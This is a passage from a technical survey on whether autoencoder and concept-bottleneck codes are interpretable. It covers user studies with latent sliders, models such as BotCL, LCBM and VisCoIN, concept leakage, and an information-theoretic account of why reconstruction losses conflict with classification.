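Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across their studies, so they required a p-value below 0.00011 instead of the usual 0.05. By this standard, the difference in questions solved between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model was significant on both data sets. The share of questions solved with the VAE was always between the other two, but its differences from them were not significant (p between 0.0009 and 0.006). No differences in time were significant either.

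In the single-dimension task, no difference between models passed the threshold, and some differences were the opposite of what was expected. On Sinelines, participants who saw grouped examples guessed 81% of the autoencoder's entries correctly but only 65% of the ground-truth model's. The autoencoder's high and low examples often looked so uniform that people could match them by eye. In the ground-truth model, a phase near zero looks almost the same as one near a full turn, so low and high examples of phase were nearly indistinguishable. Three students who thought aloud during the tasks confirmed that they had matched pictures without trying to understand the entries.

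The layout of the traversals mattered too. On dSprites, participants had trouble with questions about horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures, but answered almost every question about vertical position correctly.

The three models ranked in the same order by completion rate as by DCI and MIG. This is limited support for the scores, because two of the three models were extreme cases by design. The two VAEs had the same DCI score, 0.40, but participants found the dSprites one much harder to use (6.2 against 4.1). The students' comments suggest this was because two entries in the dSprites VAE each moved the shape diagonally, much as in a rotated code, which the student who used it found confusing. In the Sinelines VAE, one entry controlled slope and another moved the curve up and down.

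### Handwritten digits

MNIST has no list of true factors, so DCI and MIG cannot rank models trained on it. Ross and colleagues compared five kinds of model on MNIST, with 15 new participants for each version. One of them, InfoGAN, is not an autoencoder. Its generator is trained to produce pictures that a second network misclassifies as real. The semi-supervised model is a β-TCVAE with an extra entry for the digit, which it learned from labels.

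| Model | Continuous entries | Solved | Difficulty | Accumulated error (thousands) | Error on unseen digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 | 21.3 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 | 16.0 | 25.4 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 73% | 3.4 | 6.3 | 20.8 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 | 47.8 | 7.2 |
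| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 71% | 4.4 | 7.6 | 20.7 |

The model with the clearest advantage over the autoencoder had been trained with labels. With five continuous entries, its accumulated error was significantly lower than the autoencoder's, while the differences in questions solved (p = 0.0006) and difficulty (p = 0.001) narrowly missed the strict threshold. The β-TCVAE did best among the models trained without labels, but the published means and spreads imply a p-value of about 0.01 to 0.02 for its lead over the autoencoder in questions solved, which also misses the threshold. The plain VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder.

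These figures probably make the hardest models look easier to read than they are, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions. They kept 88% of participants for the ten-entry semi-supervised model but only 42% for the ten-entry autoencoder.

Ten students also worked with the autoencoder, the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model while thinking aloud, and could label the sliders as they went. Half used the five-entry versions. Some of their labels are below ("ccw" and "cw" mean counterclockwise and clockwise).

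| Model and entry | Labels |
|---|---|
| Semi-supervised, digit | "number", "Digit", "Class", "digit" |
| Semi-supervised, entry 2 | "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate", "skew rotate cw/ccw" |
| Semi-supervised, entry 1 | "up", "Widthish", "paint white", "rotate cw, change focus" |
| β-TCVAE, entry 5 | "ccw", "6-7", "7-6?" |
| β-TCVAE, entry 1 | "thickness", "0-1", "closedness", "2-0" |

At least four of the five students labelled each entry of the semi-supervised model. Their labels for the digit and the slant clearly meant the same thing, but their labels for entry 1 did not. Several labels for the β-TCVAE describe one digit turning into another, which suggests that its entries mixed digit and style. No entry of the autoencoder got more than one label. In the ten-entry β-TCVAE, the students agreed well about three entries that did nothing, so collapsed entries at least were easy to recognise.

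One participant felt able to grasp some of the β-TCVAE's entries physically but said "there's not an agreed upon word for it", so those entries were only partly concepts.

### Control and comprehension

Some models might be easier to use only because they can produce fewer different images, so moving the sliders at random succeeds more often. The β-TCVAE's high error on unseen digits fits this explanation. But the semi-supervised model reconstructed digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE and was still easier to use, and the ground-truth model for Sinelines could produce every curve exactly. Participants also improved most consistently during the task with the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, as one would expect if they were learning what the sliders did.

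However, a person can solve a question without understanding every entry in the code. A straight line with the right slope and intercept stays within 0.5 of any Sinelines curve whose amplitude is at most 0.5. Given how Ross and colleagues sampled the amplitudes, about 39% of the curves are that flat. With the ground-truth model, someone who turned the amplitude down to zero could match these curves without knowing what frequency or phase meant.

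Someone can also understand a slider but struggle to reach the threshold. Eight of the ten students complained that the percentage for digits did not match how similar the pictures looked. Students who could make no sense of a model often moved one slider at a time until the percentage stopped rising. One said this took so little effort that they could hold a conversation while doing it.

The codes were also very small. When asked whether they understood many of the semi-supervised model's entries, students gave an average agreement rating of 3.6 out of 5 for a code with five continuous entries, but 2.4 for one with ten. Ross and colleagues suspect that the limits of working memory may make a code with 100 entries unreadable unless only a few entries matter at a time.

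### Later studies with people

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) measured how much difficulty each extra entry in a code adds. Their 138 participants used between one and ten sliders to match faces drawn by StyleGAN2, a generator with no encoder. The sliders followed the main directions that PCA found in the generator's internal code. Dang and colleagues left out the agreement percentage because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had relied on it alone. Each additional slider raised the number of actions by an estimated 19%, and the task became hard at about five to ten sliders. Everyone began with the fewest sliders and worked up to the most, so practice may have hidden some of the added difficulty.

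In half of the tasks, each slider showed a five-picture traversal as a preview, redrawn whenever another slider moved. Redrawing the pictures accounts for interactions between entries. The previews reduced the number of actions by an estimated 17%, but did not make people significantly faster or more accurate. Dang and colleagues concluded that people learned from the previews how to use the sliders, but could not necessarily explain what the sliders did. Of the 78 participants who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels.

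Studies of autoencoders themselves have mostly addressed other questions. In 2025, Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo, in *Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI*, built a very similar matching game for β-VAEs, including ones trained on medical images, but had not yet tested it with users. Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, gave 16 computer scientists a VAE's code as a two-dimensional map for exploring how a separate classifier behaves. The map helped them more than a static map of the same data did in working out what change to a picture would alter the classifier's answer, but they did not have to name any entries in the code.

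People have also judged sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's internal activity from a very long code with few active entries. For *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters decided whether single entries stood mostly for one thing, and rated three designs about equally. The 21 initial participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used five pictures to name what an entry responded to, then predicted how strongly it would respond to other pictures. Two entries took them 25 minutes on average, and at that pace a code with 10,000 entries would take one person about 2,000 hours. *C²R* (2026) used a language model as the reader, and the model's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with those of three people. All three studies examined entries one at a time, so they did not test whether people can predict the effect of changing several together.

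## Classifiers that must also rebuild their input, 2017 to 2025

In Ross and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the easiest code to use came from a model that had learned the digit's class from labels. Labeling each picture's class takes less work than labeling every concept in it, and most image sets already have class labels. Several research groups have therefore trained a single code both to classify the picture and to rebuild it.

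In the basic design, an encoder turns a picture into a short list of concept values, which is the only input to both the classifier and the decoder. Training on classification alone would not make this list informative. A network trained to classify digits could use one entry for each of the ten classes, and the explanation for labeling a picture a 7 would be that the "7" entry is on. To redraw that particular 7, the decoder also needs its slant and strokes, which should tie the entries to visible content.

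Training minimises a combined loss:

total loss = classification loss + a × reconstruction loss + b × other penalties

The classification loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so it is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 2.3 for 0.1. Researchers choose the weights a and b. The other penalties typically make the list sparse or push its values towards on or off. No term in the loss involves names for the entries, so a person still has to work out what each one stands for.

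### Prototypes and self-explaining networks

An early model of this kind explained its answers by comparing each input with typical cases. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) compressed each MNIST digit into a code of 40 numbers, from which a decoder rebuilt the digit. The classifier took as input only the squared distances between the code and 15 learned points called prototypes. Each prototype is itself a possible code, so the decoder can turn it into an image.

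Each prototype has a weight for each class. For example, the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class 0, so a code at a squared distance of 1 from it loses 25.66 points from its score for 0. Two penalties keep the prototypes meaningful. One pulls each prototype towards a real encoded picture, and the other pulls every encoded picture towards some prototype. Li and colleagues tested the penalties on pictures of cars from 11 angles. When they removed the first, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. When they removed only the second, some prototypes came out nearly alike.

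The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar design. But the classifier does not always use a prototype in the way its drawing suggests. A prototype's most negative weight is usually for the class it resembles, but one of the 15 looked like a 2 and had its most negative weights for 7 and 8 (−4.82 and −4.14, against −2.69 for 2). The decoder also worked from the 40-number code, while the classifier used the 15 distances to the prototypes, so the reconstruction loss did not require those distances to describe the picture.

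Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, attached the decoder to the concept values themselves. Their network, known as SENN, computes the score for a class as

score = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the value of concept i in picture x, and θᵢ(x) is its weight for that class. If two concepts have values of 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 3 and −2, the score is 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3. The explanation is that the first concept counted for the class and the second counted slightly against it.

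A second network computes the weights from the whole picture, so the model could keep every concept value at 1 and classify using the weights alone. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that such a model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore add a stability penalty to the classification and reconstruction losses. It measures the difference between how the score responds to small changes in the pixels and how it would respond if the weights stayed fixed and only the concept values changed. The penalty restrains only the weights, so the concept values can still differ sharply between similar pictures.

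On MNIST, accuracy was 99.11% without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the penalty at its strongest. To interpret a concept, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola looked at the training pictures with the highest values for it. One concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, mostly in 7s. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 78.56%, and the concepts followed dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The network mistook one deer for a ship, apparently because the blue background counted against "deer". This diagnosis is useful, but no one tested whether other people would read the concepts the same way.

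### BotCL

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, closed the loophole by using the same weights for every picture. In their Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL), the concept values have to carry everything the classifier needs. The network computes them in four steps:

1. An image network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region.
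2. Each concept has its own learned vector. The network compares it with every region and gives the region an attention value between 0 and 1.
3. The network adds up the attention over all regions and applies the tanh function, which keeps the result below 1. A sum of 0.1 gives a concept value of 0.10, and a sum of 3 gives 0.995.
4. Each class score is a weighted sum of the concept values.

The attention shows where in the picture the network found a concept. A quantisation penalty pushes the values towards 0 or 1. Another penalty encourages a concept to pick out similar features in different pictures, and a third encourages different concepts to pick out different features.

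On/off values rule out many ways of remixing a code, because rotating a list of zeros and ones by 45 degrees gives values that are neither. But a code could still keep "stripes" and replace "spots" with "exactly one of stripes and spots", and a decoder could recover the original pair. If a class depends on spots alone, the classifier rules out this remix, because no weighted sum of the new values can detect spots.

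BotCL also uses one of two further losses. With the reconstruction loss, a decoder must rebuild the picture from the concept values alone. The contrastive loss has no decoder and is lower when pictures of the same class have similar lists of concept values. It rescales each value from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The lists (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) agree in three places and differ in one, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. The sigmoid function turns this into a probability of 0.88 that the pictures share a class. The loss is 0.13 if they do and 2.13 if they don't.

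The full loss is the classification loss plus 0.1 times the reconstruction or contrastive loss, 0.1 times the quantisation penalty, 0.01 times the consistency penalty and 0.05 times the distinctness penalty. Wang and colleagues used 20 concepts for MNIST and 15 for a set of synthetic shapes. They used 50 for CUB200, which has 200 bird species, and 50 for 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the share of correct answers.

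| Model | MNIST | CUB200 | ImageNet, 200 classes | Synthetic shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.988 | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.999 |
| SENN | 0.985 | 0.642 | 0.673 | 0.984 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 0.983 | 0.693 | 0.720 | 0.785 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.998 |

With the contrastive loss, BotCL lost almost no accuracy by classifying from a list of concepts, and it was more accurate than the ordinary network on the two sets of photographs. It was less accurate with the reconstruction loss than with the contrastive loss on every dataset except MNIST.

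### The fixed-position explanation

Wang and colleagues argue that the reconstruction loss helps only when visual elements have fixed positions. In MNIST, a 7 almost always has its sharp angle at the top right, so knowing that the angle is present is enough to draw it. Objects in photographs can be anywhere, so a list of what is present is not enough to rebuild the picture.

This could hurt the classifier as well as the decoder. Suppose the input contains a white shape of 100 pixels. If the shape always appears in the same place, a code that records only its presence can bring the squared error down to zero. If it can appear in any of 20 non-overlapping places, the decoder can do no better with that code than paint all 20 at a brightness of 1/20, which lowers the error only from 100 to 95. If an entry also records which half of the picture the shape is in, the error falls to 90. Reconstruction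 therefore favors using entries for location, even when location has nothing to do with the class.

The direction of the results fits this account, but the MNIST evidence is weak. Accuracy there was 0.3 percentage points higher with the reconstruction loss, a difference of about 30 of the 10,000 test digits, and the comparison does not include the spread over repeated runs.

SENN also rebuilds its input from its concept values, yet it scored 0.984 on the synthetic shapes, where BotCL with reconstruction scored 0.785. A reconstruction loss therefore does not ruin accuracy by itself. SENN probably does better because it computes its classifier's weights from the image, which lets the classifier compensate for a poor set of concepts in a way BotCL's can't.

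Later results on MNIST digits fit the explanation less well. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) trained BotCL with ten concepts to tell even digits from odd ones. The reconstruction version averaged 88.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, while the contrastive version averaged 98.0%. On adding two digits shown side by side, the reconstruction version averaged 17.7% and the contrastive version 44.8%. The strokes were in the same places as before, so fixed positions are not enough for the reconstruction loss to work.

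The overlap between classification and reconstruction may matter more. Recognising a digit requires much of the information a decoder needs to draw it, but knowing only whether the digit is even gives the decoder little information about its shape. In the synthetic set, only 5 of the 15 shapes determine the class, but the reconstruction loss penalises errors in all 15 equally. This would explain why the simplest-looking pictures caused the largest drop in accuracy, though no one has tested the explanation by varying the number of irrelevant shapes.

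The gap between the two versions of BotCL also overstates how much reconstruction hurts accuracy, because part of it comes from the contrastive loss, which uses the class labels a second time. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening this loss raised accuracy markedly on CUB200 and the shapes.

### What people saw in BotCL's concepts

Dropping the decoder also has a drawback, since a decoder can redraw the input with one concept switched off. In the MNIST model, one concept marked the lower end of the vertical stroke in a 9, and without it the decoder drew something like a 0. Another marked the absence of the stroke that would close a circle. When Wang and colleagues switched it off for a 7, a loop appeared and the digit looked more like a 9. For the birds, they used the contrastive loss instead of a decoder, so they could only search for the pictures with the most similar lists. Switching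 off the concept for a yellow head brought up more birds with black heads.

Wang and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe the highlighted regions by choosing phrases from a fixed list, with 20 people per concept for MNIST and 30 for CUB200. The workers could answer "none of them" if they saw nothing consistent. For comparison, they were also shown regions from the researchers' own annotations or from random scribbles.

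| Regions | MNIST, found a pattern | MNIST, pairs agreeing | CUB200, found a pattern | CUB200, pairs agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' annotations | 100% | 84% | 95% | 60% |
| BotCL | 83% | 58% | 87% | 53% |
| Random scribbles | 12% | 16% | 21% | 20% |

People could usually see something consistent in BotCL's regions, and on the birds they agreed on a description nearly as often as for the hand-made ones. However, the test covered only the regions linked to each concept, and people did not have to predict how the concept's value would affect the classifier's answer.

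The synthetic shapes allow a stricter check because the right concepts are known. With 15 concepts, BotCL's contrastive version scored 0.744 for purity, a measure of whether each concept covers a single shape. Simple clustering of the image features scored 0.978, but its classifier reached only 74.7% accuracy. BotCL's classifier was almost perfect, even though its concepts often covered several shapes at once.

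Giving BotCL too few concepts lowers its accuracy, and giving it too many tends to make training fail. It also did worse than ordinary networks when there were more than 200 classes.

### Giving the decoder more to work with

A handful of on/off values may not be enough to describe a picture, so the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) of De Santis and colleagues gives each concept an embedding as well as an on/off value. The embedding is a vector of 128 numbers that describes how the concept appears. For the concept "vehicle", it could record colour and size.

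The network compares the embedding with a learned reference vector to get the probability that the concept is present, then draws a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. If it draws a 0, it erases the embedding before it reaches the decoder. The classifier adds up weights for the concepts that drew a 1, but it computes those weights from the embeddings, so they vary from picture to picture, as in SENN.

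The loss is that of a VAE with a classifier attached: a reconstruction term, a classification term and a KL penalty that keeps each concept close to a chosen rate of use, such as 20%. De Santis and colleagues apply the penalty to each concept's average probability over a batch because they want the concept to be clearly present in some pictures and clearly absent in others. Applying it to single pictures would push every concept's probability towards 20% in every picture.

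The next table gives accuracies in per cent. Tiny ImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

| Model | Even or odd digit | Sum of two digits | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 112 |
| Ordinary network | 98.6 | 73.5 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 68.0 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 88.1 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 20.1 |
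| BotCL, contrastive | 98.0 | 44.8 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 51.1 |
| SENN | 96.1 | 59.6 | 43.5 | 38.2 | 44.8 |
| LCBM | 97.3 | 75.4 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 60.5 |

LCBM was nearly as accurate as the ordinary network on every dataset except the birds, where it was more than seven points behind. It also rebuilt pictures better than SENN and BotCL, with an error of 0.72 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 1.10 for SENN and 1.35 for BotCL. During training, LCBM's codes gained information about both the picture and the class, while SENN's and BotCL's concept values lost information about the picture as they gained information about the class, even though both models had a reconstruction loss.

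These comparisons match the number of concepts but not the amount of information. BotCL's decoder received 30 numbers for each Tiny ImageNet picture. If a fifth of LCBM's 30 concepts are on, six embeddings pass through, which is 768 numbers. A person reads only the short list of concepts, but the embeddings can carry much more information than that list.

LCBM's on/off values matched human concepts better. De Santis and colleagues paired each learned concept with the most similar labelled one and measured the match with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. For even and odd digits, LCBM scored 0.88 and SENN 0.61, because LCBM had discovered the ten digits without digit labels. On the birds, LCBM scored 0.55 and the best alternative 0.45.

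In a study, 72 people each answered 18 questions, half about LCBM and half about BotCL. They looked for the picture that did not belong in a set of five, chose a picture to complete a set, and named concepts in one or two words. With LCBM, accuracy was up to 25% higher for finding the odd picture and up to 64% higher for completing sets, and the names people gave were more alike. The pictures in each set were those that activated the concept most strongly, so the results provide little evidence about weaker activations. De Santis and colleagues concede that their simple decoder still drew the learned concepts poorly.

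*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) addressed the drawing problem with an image generator. Its network, VisCoIN, learns to translate concept values into the internal code of a StyleGAN2 generator, which has already learned to draw birds, faces or cars and stays fixed during training. To see what a concept means, one multiplies its value by up to four and compares the new picture with the old one. Raising the value of one bird concept enlarged the bird's red eye.

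VisCoIN's loss rewards reconstructions that have similar pixels to the original, are perceptually similar to it as measured by a separate image network, and get the same answer from a fixed classifier. On CUB200, VisCoIN had a larger pixel error than FLINT, an earlier concept network with an ordinary decoder (0.161 against 0.113), but its reconstructions were perceptually closer to the originals. Its accuracy was 79.4%, against 77.2% for FLINT and 80.6% for the classifier that VisCoIN learned to imitate. When each network classified its own reconstructions instead of the original photographs, accuracy fell to 58% for VisCoIN and 4.5% for FLINT, so the reconstructions had lost much of what identifies a species.

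In VisCoIN, training a model to rebuild its input was not enough to tie its concepts to visible content. Parekh and colleagues set the most important concepts for a bird's classification to zero, redrew the bird and measured how far the probability of its species fell. The median drop was 0.146. When they trained without the loss term that encourages the rebuilt picture to be classified the same way as the original, the drop was only 0.001, although the reconstructions were slightly better. The decoder had learned to draw the bird without the concepts visibly controlling the features that identified its species. Doubling the term's weight raised the drop to 0.236 but made the reconstructions noticeably worse.

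VisCoIN's decoder also receives more than its classifier does. Each of the 256 bird concepts is a grid of nine numbers, and the classifier uses only the largest. A second, unnamed code of the same total size goes only to the decoder. This code improves the reconstruction, but it can carry visible properties that don't appear in any concept.

Parekh and colleagues named the concepts themselves and left a user study to future work. Some concepts changed two things at once, such as squinting eyes and a beard. Also, if a concept encoded a feature that the generator cannot draw, that feature would not appear in its images.

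### Values that carry more than their names

Leakage, the extra information that a concept value carries beyond its name, can be hard to detect. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that encodes a basketball team's name in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict that a person is male. The concept may still be accurate, so checking it against labels would not reveal the leakage.

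*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of leakage. The first is the mutual information that a learned concept value has with the answer beyond what the true concept has. The second is extra information that the value carries about other concepts.

In one test case, Parisini and colleagues used two on/off concepts, and the answer is "yes" if at least one is on. If all four combinations are equally common, the first concept carries 0.31 bits about the answer, out of a possible 0.81. But a network could give the first concept a value of 0.9 when it is on, 0.4 when only the second is on, and 0 when both are off. Rounding would always give the right label for the first concept, yet the unrounded value would be enough to determine the answer. When the researchers trained networks with only a weak penalty for wrong concepts,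 the values drifted towards this pattern.

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would remove this particular leak, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an improvised bottleneck. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that on/off values reduce leakage but do not eliminate it. Parisini and colleagues consider a model free of leakage if it also learns the concepts separately from the task.

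BotCL learns concepts without concept labels, and its concept values also record details such as how much of the picture a concept covers. Accuracy therefore fell when Wang and colleagues strengthened the penalty that pushes the values towards 0 or 1. The reconstruction loss is meant to tie concepts to visible content, but it also rewards storing these details, since the size of a wing or stripe helps the decoder to draw it.

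Embeddings leave far more room for leakage. Parisini and colleagues studied a supervised model that gives each concept a vector and found that its accuracy came mainly from extra information about the task. LCBM has a similar structure, and its accuracy rose with embedding size before levelling off. A person who reads "vehicle: on" cannot tell whether the classifier used the presence of a vehicle or details in the concept's 128-number embedding.

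Leakage is hard to measure when no one has labelled the concepts. Park had labels, and shuffled them among the training pictures before retraining, so that they were unrelated to the picture or its class. On CIFAR-10, a model that used only the meaning of its concepts should then be right 10% of the time, by chance, and any higher accuracy is leakage. A model that took its concepts from automatic labels and passed on continuous values leaked strongly. BotCL, LCBM and VisCoIN have no concept labels to shuffle, and the only stated meaning of an entry is the name someone gave it after looking at examples.

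*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be benign, because real concept lists are rarely complete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a network without leakage may be unable to recognise reptiles. Leakage is benign only if the network still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts, which training can encourage by also requiring good answers when all the concepts have their true values.

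Espinosa Zarlenga adds that no network can fully explain its answers with an incomplete list of concepts, whether or not the network leaks. Without leakage, a missing concept lowers accuracy, so the user can see that the list is incomplete, but leakage keeps accuracy high and hides the gap. That may be acceptable to someone who mainly wants correct answers, but it is a serious drawback for anyone using the list to find out which concepts the data contain.

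## The 2024 analysis of why rebuilding an image is harder than naming its class

BotCL classified photographs less accurately with a reconstruction loss than with a contrastive one. Such a conflict between reconstruction and classification has two possible causes, which are easy to confuse. Rebuilding a picture may take more information than naming its class, so that a code long enough to identify the class is too short to rebuild the picture. Or reconstruction may fill a short code with details irrelevant to the class, leaving out information the classifier needs.

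Counting bits shows that rebuilding an image takes more information than naming its class. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argued in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that training a model to reconstruct images also leads it to learn the wrong information for perception. They supported this with a theorem and several experiments, though other results from the same year limit how broadly the claim applies.

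### Counting the bits

A label that picks one of 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or just under 10. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. The raw picture is about 120,000 times as large as its label.

The raw count overstates how much information a decoder needs, because pictures are compressible. dSprites is an extreme case, with so few different pictures that 19.5 bits are enough to identify any one of its 4,096-pixel images. Photographs vary more, but they are still compressible because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A 96 by 96 photograph from the STL-10 set takes about 47,000 bits as a JPEG file instead of 221,000. If a 224 by 224 photograph shrank by the same factor, it would take about 256,000 bits, more than 25,000 times as many as the label. JPEG also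 discards some detail, so an exact copy would take more.

These JPEG sizes come from Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, who worked out how few bits prediction needs. They considered whole families of tasks instead of a single one. The user first lists changes that should never affect an answer, such as shifting a picture slightly or brightening it. Pictures that differ only by such changes form a group. If X is the picture and M(X) is its group, the theorem gives the minimum size of a code as

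bits needed = H(M(X)) − δ = H(X) − H(X | M(X)) − δ

H(X) is the entropy of the pictures, or the average number of bits needed to store one exactly. H(X | M(X)) is the part of that entropy that only distinguishes pictures within the same group. δ is the extra prediction loss, in bits, that the user will accept on any task in the family.

For example, storing 1,000 coin flips takes 1,000 bits. If no task depends on the order of the flips, one needs to store only the number of heads, which takes at most 10 bits, or about 6 on average with good compression.

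To test the idea on photographs, Dubois and colleagues compressed the codes that CLIP computes for images and trained small classifiers on the results. They used the same compressor for eight image sets and had trained it on none of them. The table shows five of these sets, including PCam, which contains images of biological tissue. The last column gives the accuracy of separate networks that worked from the full pictures.

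| Image set | JPEG, bits per picture | Compressed code, bits per picture | Accuracy from the code | Accuracy from full pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,490,000 | 1,350 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Pets | 181,000 | 1,210 | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| PCam | 96,000 | 1,490 | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| STL-10 | 47,100 | 1,340 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,500 | 1,410 | 95.2% | 96.7% |

ImageNet's JPEG files are large because most of its images are bigger than 224 by 224 pixels. The compressed code is about 1,100 times smaller than the JPEG file and supports the same accuracy. It is still about 135 times larger than a label, partly because it has to serve many tasks. When Dubois and colleagues used labels to tailor a compressor to a single task, recognising MNIST digits, it needed 5.7 bits, not far above the minimum of 3.3.

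Dubois and colleagues warn that the discarded information cannot be recovered, so a code that keeps only what a caption would mention may not let someone later outline the objects in a picture. They also list interpretability as a weakness, since a compressor without a decoder produces no images for people to inspect.

A code that rebuilds every pixel exactly also contains the class, because a classifier could work from the rebuilt image. So the difference in bits does not by itself make reconstruction a bad way to learn about classes. The difference becomes a problem when the code is too small to hold everything in the image.

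### An example with two features

Suppose each picture in a set has two independent features. Background brightness follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 9. A mark on the object has the value −1 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. The mark alone determines the class. The encoder and decoder are linear, and the code has one entry.

The total variance is 10. If the code holds the brightness, the decoder rebuilds the brightness exactly and fills in the average value, 0, for the mark. The squared error is then 1 on average, or 10% of the variance. If the code holds the mark instead, the error is 9, or 90%. So the best code for reconstruction holds the brightness. The code that holds the mark would allow perfect classification, but even the most powerful classifier would be right only half the time with the brightness code, because brightness is unrelated to the class.

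Storing the sum of the two features in the code is a compromise that doesn't help much. The reconstruction error rises from 1 to 1.8, and the best classifier is still right only 63% of the time. A very flexible encoder could pack both features into one number, much like the encoder that numbers its pictures, but noise in the code makes such packing less accurate.

A second entry lets the code hold both features, which removes the conflict. However, a KL penalty can remove that entry. By the threshold in Kalinin's two-picture model, even a standard VAE with a decoder variance of 1 would lose the mark, no matter how many entries its code had.

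### Small objects under squared error

In photographs, the low-variance feature is often a small object. Squared error adds up over pixels, so an object's weight in the loss depends on how many pixels it covers and how much it differs from the background.

Suppose a ball covers 100 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph and differs from the background by 0.5 in each of its three colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving the ball out of the reconstruction adds 100 × 3 × 0.5² = 75 to the squared error. Making the whole picture too bright by 0.05, which many people would not notice, adds 224 × 224 × 3 × 0.05², or about 376. An encoder with room to record only the ball or the overall brightness would therefore reduce the error more by recording the brightness.

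*Representation Learning*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes an autoencoder trained with squared error that rebuilt the scene in front of a robot but left out the ping-pong ball the robot was supposed to handle. The same robot could handle larger objects, such as baseballs. In the chapter's other example, a network trained to draw heads left off the ears, which differ little in brightness from the surrounding skin.

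Pihlgren, Sandin and Liwicki (2020), in *Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss*, measured how much position information such a code loses. They trained autoencoders on 64 by 64 pixel images from a game in which a small spacecraft lands on the moon, then trained small networks to predict the craft's position from the code. For autoencoders trained with squared error on pixels, lengthening the code from 32 entries to 256 reduced the average prediction error only from 13.4 pixels to 13.2.

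Pihlgren and colleagues then replaced the pixel comparison with a perceptual loss, which compares how the early layers of a trained image classifier respond to the input and to the reconstruction. With 256 entries, the error fell to 1.4 pixels. In their example, the reconstruction that shows the craft has a higher pixel error than the one that omits it, so selecting the model with the lower pixel error would have given the worse code for this task.

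Squared error also gives little credit for fine patterns. Suppose a picture consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. A reconstruction with the stripes shifted by one pixel gets every pixel wrong, for an average squared error of 1, while a plain grey rectangle has an error of only 0.25. Encoding the fact that the picture is striped therefore doesn't help the decoder reduce the error unless the code also records exactly where the stripes lie. A classifier can use the striped pattern to recognise a zebra without the position of each stripe.

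The weakness also affects detectors that rely on reconstruction error. *PARDINUS* (2023) describes a system that filters out empty pictures from wildlife cameras. An animal that fills a small part of the frame adds very little to the error of the whole picture, so the system measures the error in each block separately.

### From regression to principal components

Balestriero and LeCun's theorem generalises the two-feature example to any data set, as long as all the networks are linear. An encoder V produces a code with K entries, which goes to both a decoder Z and a classifier W. The pictures are the columns of a matrix X, and the labels are the columns of Y, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training minimises

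‖WᵀVᵀX − Y‖² + λ‖ZᵀVᵀX − X‖²

The first term is the squared error of the classifier's scores, the second is the reconstruction error, and λ is the weight on reconstruction.

For any given encoder, the best classifier and the best decoder are ordinary least-squares fits with a known formula. Substituting them into the loss leaves a problem in V alone. Its solution depends on a table with one row and one column for each picture:

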